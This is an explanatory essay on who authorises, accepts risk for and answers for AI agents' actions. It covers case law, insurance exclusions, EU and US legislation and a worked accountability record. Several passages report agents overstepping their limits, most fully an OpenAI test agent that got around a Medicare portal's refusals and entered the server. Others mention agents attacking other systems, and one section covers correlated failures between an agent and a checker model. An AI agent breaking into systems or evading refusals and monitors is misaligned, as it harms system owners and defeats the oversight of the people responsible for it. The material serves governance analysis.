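Companies also deal with risk by agreeing who will pay for any losses. In its December 2024 terms of use for individual users, OpenAI limited its liability to $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. It also told users to check the system's output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Business software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability in a similar way.

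Suppose the British shop pays a vendor £5,000 a month for its refund agent, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to 12 months' fees. If the vendor's mistake causes the £2 million loss, the shop can recover at most £60,000 and must bear the other £1.94 million, or 97%. A contract may also require the shop to compensate the vendor if a customer sues it. (Some liability imposed by statute survives whatever the contract provides.)

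Such a contract moves the cost of a fault to the shop, but doesn't show that anyone there found that cost tolerable. The person who signed may have been a buyer comparing monthly prices. The vendor could still enforce the liability limit, because the contract binds the company even if its directors never considered the worst case. The shop should therefore give its Risk-acceptor the liability clause and an estimate of the largest possible loss before the buyer signs.

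The contract also does not bind outsiders, such as a stranger who receives a customer's bank details by mistake or a company that the agent breaks into, because they never agreed to it. They can bring any claims the law gives them against the shop or the vendor, and the contract affects only how those two split the costs.

An insurer can cover part of the shop's loss for a premium, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. For certain professional and directors' policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI.

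Insurers have good reason to be wary of faults that can affect many customers at once. They can cover many shops against fire because the shops rarely all burn down at the same time. But a thousand shops that use the same vendor's agent could all start paying false refunds on the same morning. Each shop might regard the risk as rare and affordable with insurance, while their insurer would face all the claims together.

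Armilla, which sells specialist AI insurance through Lloyd's of London, has offered a policy that pays when a system performs worse than it did at the start. If an agent's error rate rises from 0.5% to 5%, the shop might have a claim, but not for the 50 wrong refunds a month that it already expected. To prove that performance has worsened, the shop must first have measured the agent's usual error rate.

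An exclusion can also remove the basis for an earlier decision without anyone at the shop noticing. The finance director may have accepted the risk of a £2 million fault because the shop's policy would have paid for most of it. If the insurer adds an AI exclusion at the next renewal, the shop would bear the whole loss from such a fault, and the director will need to decide again even though the agent and its limits haven't changed.

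## The accountable party: who must answer and bear the consequences

The Accountable party has to explain what went wrong and bear the consequences. A contract or an insurance policy can settle who pays for a faulty refund without anyone explaining how it happened. Courts and legislatures usually make an organisation accountable, which has money and can open its records. They differ over whether it should be the company that uses the agent, the company that built it, or both. British financial regulators also hold named managers to account.

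### The parts of accountability

Bovens's definition requires a forum that can question the accountable party, pass judgement and impose consequences. If the kettle company's agent wrongly refuses a customer's claim, she needs five things, and she may be left with nothing if any one of them is missing.

| Part | For the refused customer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A forum | A complaints office, a court or a regulator | Suing costs more than the kettle |
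| A duty to explain | The company must give its reasons | It answers as a courtesy, and stops when the questions become awkward |
| Access to the facts | Logs, instructions and test results | The vendor holds the logs and refuses to share them |
| Power to put things right | Someone can pay her and correct the agent | The help desk can only apologise |
| A sanction that bites | Damages, a fine or a lost job | The fine is smaller than the savings from careless refusals |

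Bovens does not list the power to put things right, but it may matter most to the customer. A manager who can fully explain the refusal but cannot release the money has done little to help her.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2020), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that responsibility involves both an agent who acts and a "patient" who is affected and may demand reasons. The explanation is owed to the patient, so it has to make sense to her. "Your claim scored 0.83 for fraud risk" may satisfy an engineer, but a customer who is told "We found no order under this email address" can reply that she used another one. On this view, a company that has explained itself fully to its regulator may still owe its customers an explanation.

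### Air Canada's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied in time, and the airline refused. He had kept a screenshot of the conversation.

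He took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason why a customer should trust one page over another.

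The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, the chatbot's answer was misleading, the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers awarded him C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Moffatt could bring his claim in an inexpensive forum, had his own copy of the evidence, and faced an opponent that could easily pay. Customers of an agent that works in the background may have no such copy. The decision does not bind other courts, and it did not settle how much testing counts as reasonable care. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence, although the passenger would have lost the same amount.

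### Workday and the employers' agent

Air Canada used the chatbot. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, concerns whether people can also hold the software's supplier to account. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

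Workday replied that it was not his employer and did not make hiring decisions. But the main US discrimination statutes extend an employer's duties to its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let much of the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Because the agent in this theory is the company, the theory avoids the objection that a program cannot be an agent in law. Lin also declined to distinguish between decisions by software and by people, because doing so could gut the discrimination laws.

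She rejected Mobley's alternative theory, that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period.

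Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. In the first, the court assumed Mobley's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and the second concerned whether the applicants had enough in common to proceed together. How Workday and the employers would split any liability is also undecided. If the theory survives, a vendor could not escape these statutes merely by pointing out that its customer was the employer. The theory would fit a vendor whose software decides which applicants advance more closely than one whose software only stores applications.

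### Barring the excuse that the AI did it

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The statute removes an excuse but does not create liability. If the refund agent sends a customer's money to a stranger, the kettle company cannot defeat her claim by saying the agent decided on its own. It can still argue that its agent did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was more at fault. Two of these arguments are close to the one the statute forbids. "Nobody told it to do that" is probably barred, but "nobody could have known that it would do that" may count as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. Defence lawyers will probably rephrase the barred argument as a permitted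 one, and judges will have to tell them apart.

AB 316 also gives no formula for dividing a loss between the vendor and the deployer. Colorado adopted a rule in 2026 based on relative fault. Suppose a court finds the vendor 70% at fault for a $100,000 loss and the deployer 30%. If each has to pay only its own share and the vendor is bankrupt, the victim collects only $30,000. Making each liable for the whole sum would protect the victim, but a deployer with a minor part in the harm might then pay for all of it.

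Judging relative fault also requires evidence of what each party did, which a victim seldom has. Since the software cannot bear a share of the fault, whoever divides it must assign the software's share to someone else. The mock jurors in the experiment often assigned it to the user or the victim.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties before anything goes wrong. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select staff or banks use to assess a person's credit. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

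| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess and reduce the risks, test the system, document it, and design it so that people can oversee it | Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it |
| During use | Monitor performance and report serious incidents, in general within 15 days of learning of them | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
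| Towards people affected | Supply the information a deployer needs to use the system properly | Tell people when the system helps to decide about them, and explain its part in certain decisions on request |

A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes it substantially, takes on the provider's duties. This matters for agents because a company may connect a general model to its own tools and end up with a system that the model's supplier never assessed. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small companies.

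Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Until then, people have to rely on other law, such as data protection, for much of what the Act will give them.

The Act also relies mostly on regulators for enforcement. Fines go to the state, so a rejected job applicant gets none of the money. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make civil claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. National courts still decide most claims on the basis of fault.

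### Defective software as a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive helps some victims because it does not require them to prove fault. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage she suffered.

A claimant who sues over an AI system may not know what went wrong inside it. The directive therefore lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible, and presume the product defective if the manufacturer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It also remains liable for defects that arise later from updates or further learning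 under its control.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they do not use professionally. If a faulty agent deletes a family's photographs, they may have a claim. A customer whose refund goes to a stranger cannot claim, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. A company whose server an agent has damaged cannot claim either, because it is not an individual.

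The directive also keeps a defence for manufacturers who show that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover when they released the product or while it was under their control. Member states may remove that defence. Where they keep it, a victim of a novel failure may go uncompensated, though the test is the best knowledge available, not just what the manufacturer's own engineers knew.

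### A bill on agents that hack

After OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law at issue in Amazon's case against Perplexity, to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop operators or developers.

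Congress had not passed the bill when the law firm Dickinson Wright described it on 9 November in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The bill's prospects are uncertain because President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. The firm also points out that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, so a customer could take on new duties under the bill and lose any claim against its supplier.

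"Recklessly" normally describes the state of mind of a person who knows of a risk and unreasonably takes it. An agent has no state of mind that a court recognises, so prosecutors would need to show that a person or company was reckless. Hawley seems to intend this. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he compares agents to products and wants liability for companies that recklessly design them and users who recklessly deploy them.

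The developer's part of the bill is easier to apply, because "had reason to know" does not require proof of what anyone was thinking. A laboratory that has scored its own model on hacking tests could hardly deny that it knew. But the bill would cover only hacking, so an agent that defames a volunteer or mistakenly deletes its owner's database would be outside it unless its actions also amounted to a hacking offence.

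### Harm that nobody could foresee

Most claims over AI agents will probably still depend on negligence law, under which a defendant is liable only for harm that a reasonable person in its position could have foreseen. Two older cases show how courts apply that limit.

In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and sparks from welding set it alight. The court accepted that nobody could reasonably have expected that oil to burn on water, so it held that the ship's charterers were not liable for the fire. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him badly. The court found the defendant liable even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion, because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

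The result therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Suppose the kettle company's agent cannot find a proof of delivery and breaks into the courier's server to look for one. A court might find this foreseeable if it described the harm as "unauthorised use of someone else's data", but not if it described it as "a refund program committing a burglary". The model's developer has less excuse for not foreseeing the break-in than the kettle company does, because the developer tests for such behaviour and reads about other developers' incidents, which the kettle company may never have heard of.

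Foreseeability also isn't enough to establish negligence. If the shop foresaw the danger but took every reasonable precaution, the courier bears the loss unless some other rule applies.

Singapore published a discussion paper on liability for AI in May 2026, but its courts had already faced an early form of the problem in a contract case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led one trader's program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the trader sued and won. The exchange's defence of mistake depended on what the trader had known, but no person at the trader had taken part in the sales. The courts therefore looked at what the programmer had known and believed when he wrote the program. This was reasonable because the program was deterministic, meaning it always did the same thing given the same inputs.

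That approach is much less useful for an agent built on a language model. No programmer wrote a rule about couriers' servers, and nobody's beliefs on the subject determined what the agent did. A court could look at the people who trained, tested and deployed the agent, but if they honestly and reasonably didn't expect it to act as it did, the victim has no one to sue in negligence.

Legislators can fill that gap with strict liability, so that whoever runs the agent pays even without fault. The victim then gets compensation, and the deployer has a reason to look for dangers that nobody has yet identified. But strict liability could ruin a small shop over a failure it could not have prevented, unless the shop can insure against it or recover the money from the developer. The British Parliament's business committee has called for a clear liability regime but does not choose between these rules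 in its main recommendations. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee counts inadequate liability arrangements and routes to redress among ten weaknesses in British safeguards.

### Naming a manager in advance

When a company answers for an agent, each employee may say the agent was somebody else's responsibility. British financial regulators faced the same problem after the 2008 banking crisis. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

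A regulator must approve each senior manager, and each manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. Larger firms also keep a map of how those responsibilities fit together, which should expose any gaps. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but it must prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in the post. For other staff who could do serious harm, such as financial advisers, the firm rather than a regulator must certify each year that they are fit for the job.

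In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its main IT supplier adequately. He had relied on the supplier's assurance that it was ready. A manager who accepts a vendor's word that its AI agent is safe would be in a similar position.

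The regulators have so far applied the existing regime to AI instead of creating a special post. In a 2022 discussion paper, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked whether they should add a specific responsibility for AI, and most respondents thought the existing framework was enough. The FCA's *AI Update* of April 2024 says that a firm's use of AI in any business area falls within a senior manager's responsibilities. At larger firms, the heads of operations and risk would usually be involved.

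How much a manager must do remains uncertain. Reasonable steps for a model that scores loan applications are fairly well understood, but there are few precedents for an agent that chooses its own actions. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

Firms could still give the title to scapegoats without power, though the regulator can compare each written statement with the manager's real authority. The regime therefore depends on the regulator having enough staff to check. An unregulated company can use the same kind of written statement, but it has no regulator with the power to fine the person named in it.

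### The Medicare portal

After an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system in June 2026, some parts of accountability followed slowly and others never did. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament, describes an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

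The portal refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent got around the refusals. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had sent instructions through the server's public reporting page without a password, and the server had carried them out. The agent read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

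| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, inform the national signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
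| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review |
| 23 November | The government tables almost 100 pages of correspondence |

For 83 days after the intrusion, no forum could act, because nobody in the Australian government knew about it. OpenAI itself apparently did not know for much of that time. It found the incident in a review of old test runs that it began after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But 29 of the 83 days came after its security team had recorded the breach. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, even met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics'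 *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. (That does not establish that Altman knew about the breach by then.)

Services Australia then took nine more days to tell the Prime Minister's office. It had rated the incident "low" in impact. The agency also had to explain why it had not noticed the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese promised investigators would look into this failure. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. He may have wanted time to secure the portal, which is a normal reason for delay. But if OpenAI had agreed, the two organisations with most to explain would have decided together when to inform the public.

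### What OpenAI told parliament

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opened his appearance before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney with an apology. Altman had declined to attend. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) suggests that sending Kwon signalled seriousness while attracting less publicity.

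At the hearing, Kwon explained to the committee that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and said it now thought it better to send partial information at once. When asked why the company had not gone to ministers, he said its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts (quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

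That admission shows the weakest part of the process. The committee could summon a witness, but it depended largely on the company it was questioning to supply the facts. OpenAI held the records of what its agent had done, chose what to review and reported the results. Services Australia could check its own server logs, which would show the agent's requests to the portal but not why the agent made them or who had approved the test.

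The minister responsible for the agency afterwards asked it to move the portal's data to a newer government platform, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI began monitoring training runs in real time, with an alarm for forbidden contact with the internet, and told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. These changes show that questioning can alter a company's behaviour without a fine, though OpenAI was also facing investigations elsewhere over similar incidents.

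### The missing sanction

Nobody has been punished for the breach. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics, a news aggregator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law. No court has considered whether OpenAI broke the law. Ordinary hacking offences depend on what a person knew or intended, and it is hard to identify anyone at OpenAI who intended to enter the portal.

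The government's review proposed a "failure to prevent" offence for this situation. A company would commit the offence if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Australia already has a comparable offence for foreign bribery, and prosecutors do not have to prove that any director wanted the bribe paid. In the portal case, the offence would shift attention from the agent's choice to the safeguards around the test, and there is evidence about those safeguards. The government has so far only agreed to consider the proposal.

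Reporting rules may change sooner. At the time of the breach, companies could choose whether to notify the government (LBC, *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*). The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and intrusions by agents (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The government also plans an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that do not report quickly or that refuse independent checks. It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

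The committee wants to reduce dependence on companies' own accounts. Its early advice of 12 October, described in Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. None of the 46 recommendations in its final report changes the law by itself. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the experts would have access like that of employees, and that regulators could not use certain compulsory reports as grounds for penalties but could still penalise a company on evidence they had gathered independently.

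This protection gives up some ability to punish companies in return for a better chance of learning what went wrong. Companies that expect a fine each time they admit a fault will admit fewer, and in June the government had no other way to find out what had happened. But if the company's report is the only evidence, a regulator may learn exactly what happened and be unable to penalise the company. Independent experts inside the company would make that less likely, because they could supply their own evidence.

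The public has had less of an explanation than the government. The Prime Minister's department carried out the review with several other bodies, including Services Australia, which had itself failed to notice the intrusion. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. On Coeckelbergh's view, the public, whose health system it was, is owed an account in terms it can use. It has received an apology, a list of reforms and a file of emails, but no official finding on why the safeguards failed at either end.

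### Could the AI itself be accountable?

In 2020 the European Parliament decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. In February 2017 it had asked the Commission to consider, among other options, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. Making the agent answer for a harmful act may seem simpler if the act was its own choice, but more than 150 experts objected to the proposal in an open letter in 2018.

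The proposal has precedents in law, which already treats some non-human things as parties. A company can own property and be sued. Under maritime law, a creditor can bring a claim against a ship, have it arrested in port and be paid from its sale, even if the owner is abroad and hard to trace. An AI agent could similarly have a registered fund or an insurance policy. The courier whose server it broke into would claim against the fund without having to prove which of several companies was at fault.

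Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the main objections to giving an AI system separate legal status in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). An AI system has nothing to lose, so a judgment against it alone changes nobody's behaviour. Worse, its owners could use it to avoid liability. Suppose the kettle company gives its refund agent separate legal status and a fund of $10,000, and fraudsters then use the agent to take $450,000 from customers' accounts. If the customers can sue only the agent, they recover about 2% of their losses, while the company keeps the money it saved by using the agent.

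Lawmakers could require a larger fund, or let courts pursue the owners when the fund runs out. Either change would protect the customers, but the owners would again be paying, and the law could have made them liable from the start. The fund would still help where the owner is anonymous, as with the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, provided somebody had to pay into it before the agent could operate.

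Two more recent proposals are meant to avoid the shield. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggest imposing legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights or full personality, and requiring developers to design agents that obey the law. A court could then ask whether the agent's conduct would have been unlawful for a person. It needs to answer that question before it can hold a company liable for the conduct, and the company would still be the one to pay.

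Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), arguing that future AI systems with their own goals should be able to hold property and make contracts, partly because a system with something to lose would have a reason to cooperate with people. That would answer the objection about sanctions if such systems existed and cared about losing their property. The refund agent shows no sign of caring, so fining it would only move money between accounts.

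## How an organisation can keep the four roles visible

A customer whose refund goes missing wants an answer within days, long before a court or regulator would get involved. Whether she gets one depends largely on what the company decided and wrote down before its AI agent started work.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, gives detailed advice on these preparations in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) launched the framework in January 2026, and its *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The May 2026 version takes account of comments from more than 60 companies. It advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before using it, make people meaningfully accountable, test and monitor the agent,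 and give users the information they need to use it responsibly.

### Listing the agents and sorting their actions

A company can't name anyone to answer for an agent it doesn't know about. The kettle company bought its refund agent, so it knows about that one. But someone in marketing may have connected another agent to the customer database, and a software supplier may have added a third in an update.

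IMDA asks organisations to give every agent its own identity, tie that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and record all identities and permissions in a central catalogue. A person is the safest of the three options, because a supervising agent cannot answer for anything and everyone in a department may assume a colleague is dealing with the problem.

The refund agent can read an order, send money or delete a record, and these actions carry very different risks, so the company needs to sort actions as well as agents. One of IMDA's case studies describes how Dayos, a company that sells automation software, did this for its own IT requests. Dayos asked how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

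| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Find the cause and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

Dayos treats every action in the largest group as reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but the person who received it may already have read other people's salaries. Whether an action counts as reversible should depend on whether the company can undo its consequences. The company can easily correct an underpaid refund, but it usually can't recover money sent to a fraudster.

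### Naming people for each group

The company then names an Authoriser, a Risk-acceptor and an Accountable party for each group of actions. IMDA advises that people should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves, that permissions should be narrow and time-limited, and that the organisation should record each delegation.

Its advice on risk acceptance is much less detailed. Organisations should determine whether the residual risk is tolerable and "can be accepted", but the passage does not indicate who should decide. Elsewhere the framework gives senior leaders the job of setting the approach to risk management, so a company might infer that these leaders either decide or choose someone who will.

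A case study from the accounting firm PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft parts of internal reports, has a similar omission. The project owner answers for its responsible use, a technology risk team advises on controls, a development team builds and monitors the agents, and specialists approve the drafts. The case study doesn't name anyone who accepted the remaining risk, although the firm's wider rules may do so.

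The kettle company should record both a post and the person who holds it. An employee with a problem can telephone a person, and the post shows who takes over when that person leaves.

### A completed action record

The kettle company's record for small refunds might look like this, with invented figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actions covered | Refunds of up to $100, paid to the card used for the order |
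| Harm and reversibility | Small loss per refund; money paid to the wrong person is hard to recover |
| Actor | The refund agent, version 14, using its own login; dated copies of its instructions and settings are in the archive |
| Authoriser | The shop's manager, 1 February |
| Risk-acceptor | The operations director, 1 February. He accepts about $8,000 a month in ordinary errors and up to $100,000 from any one fault. The board has given him power to accept losses of that size |
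| Conditions of acceptance | The payment system enforces the $100 limit, the choice of card and a daily cap of $40,000; a clerk checks 50 refunds a day |
| Accountable party | The company answers to customers through its head of customer service, who can see the logs and pay compensation. The operations director answers to the board |
| Power to stop the agent | Any clerk on duty; only the manager may restart it |
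| Expiry | 31 July |
| Earlier review | A new model, tool or supplier; changed instructions; losses above $10,000 in a month; a change in insurance; the departure of anyone named here |

This record covers a class of actions. For each refund, the payment system also adds a log entry with the time, amount, order number, destination card and version of the agent. The agent should not write or edit that entry, because its description of what it did may be wrong. A delegation token can supply the agent's identity if the payment system stores the token.

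Suppose a customer complains on 23 March that she returned an $85 kettle two weeks ago and has not received a refund. The head of customer service looks up the order and finds that the agent sent $85 on 9 March to a card the customer had not used. The agent had acted on an email from someone else, who gave her order number and asked for the money on a "new card".

According to the log, the agent is the Actor. Under the record, refunds may go only to the original card. This payment went elsewhere, so nobody authorised it and the Authoriser entry stays blank. The director's acceptance of the risk does not cover the payment either, because he had required the payment system to check the card, but an engineer had set it to check only the amount.

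The head of customer service pays the customer $85 that day. He tells her that the company sent her refund to another person's card after a false message, and that it has stopped the agent until the payment system checks the card. The director has to decide whether to accept the risk again after the repair.

Without the record, an employee would probably have seen an $85 refund, within the $100 limit, marked "completed" and told the customer she had already been paid. The record doesn't show whether the engineer was careless. If nobody had told the engineer about the card condition, whoever should have done so may be at fault.

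### Reviewing, stopping and rehearsing

The agent's access to the payment system should end on 31 July unless someone renews it, because an expiry date has little effect if the agent keeps working after it. In Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's case studies, a user's approval for file edits lasts for one session, but approval for a shell command can last for the whole project, even though shell commands can do far more damage. Tencent compensates with monitoring that can trigger a new approval request when a familiar command looks suspicious.

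Some changes call for a review before the expiry date. IMDA recommends one when the model, tools, business or law changes, or when the agent behaves oddly. It suggests a lighter review for small edits to the agent's instructions. But changing one sentence in those instructions can affect thousands of refunds, so the company should run the same set of test claims after every edit.

Someone must be able to stop the agent whenever it is running. A clerk who sees strange refunds at night should not need her manager's permission to stop them, or fear a reprimand if she is wrong. Restarting the agent should take more authority than stopping it, because a needless pause usually does less harm than a fault that continues. IMDA also recommends that systems block an action that needs approval if the approver cannot be reached.

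A rehearsal shows whether these arrangements work. The company could put a false refund request into a test copy of the system, then time how long its staff take to notice the payment, stop the agent, find the record and compensate the customer. It might discover that the clerk's login cannot stop the agent, or that the vendor's emergency number reaches the sales office. Few companies seem to hold such rehearsals. State of AI cites a 2026 survey of 950 respondents by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, in which 73% of organisations gave AI agents access to live data and processes but only 20% had tested a plan for responding to an AI incident.

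### Which roles need different people

Accountants separate the tasks of approving payments, handling money and keeping the books. A clerk who does all three can invent a supplier, approve its invoice, pay it and hide the payment in the accounts. If different people do these jobs, a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice, and a second person may catch an honest mistake. Security engineers apply the same idea when they require two people's keys to open a sensitive system.

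The refund agent handles money, so it should not be able to raise its own limit or alter the log. The manager wants a short queue of claims, so someone else should judge whether the losses are tolerable. The engineer who configured the agent should not be the only one to test it. But the director who accepts the risk should also answer for it to the board, which gives him a reason to read the figures before signing.

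A company may try to save money by having a second AI model check the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why this can protect less than it seems to. Standards for checking software usually call for organisational independence, such as a separate team with its own budget, but two separate companies can still use the same AI model, or models trained on much the same data, and make the same mistakes.

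Let b be the chance that the refund agent gets a particular claim wrong, and t the chance that the checker misses the error. If the two make their mistakes independently on any given claim, the share of all claims in which an error gets through is

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E means the average over all claims. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when claims that are hard for the agent also tend to be hard for the checker. Suppose a tenth of the kettle company's 20,000 monthly claims are hard for both.

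| | Ordinary claims | Difficult claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Agent's errors | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Checker's chance of missing an error | 5% | 55% | 10% on average |
| Errors that get through | 5 | 55 | 60 |

A manager who knew only that the checker misses 10% of errors would expect 20 of the 200 to get through, but 60 do. Ghanem calls the ratio of the actual number to the expected one, here 3, the coincident-failure ratio. A company can estimate it by planting errors at random among the claims, then dividing the share of the agent's own errors that the checker misses by the share of planted errors it misses.

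A fixed rule that compares the refund card with the order card doesn't share the model's blind spots, but it catches only mismatched cards. A human checker can lose her independence too, if she sees the agent's decision before forming her own view. The company could ask her to decide some claims before it shows her the agent's answer. Studies of pairs of models suggest that models which write, defend and test software will fail together, but Ghanem treats this as a hypothesis because nobody has yet measured all three roles at once.

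### What a RACI chart leaves out

Many companies already use a RACI chart (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed) to assign work. The kettle company's chart for small refunds could be complete and still leave the important questions unanswered.

| RACI label | Entry for "issue small refunds" | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
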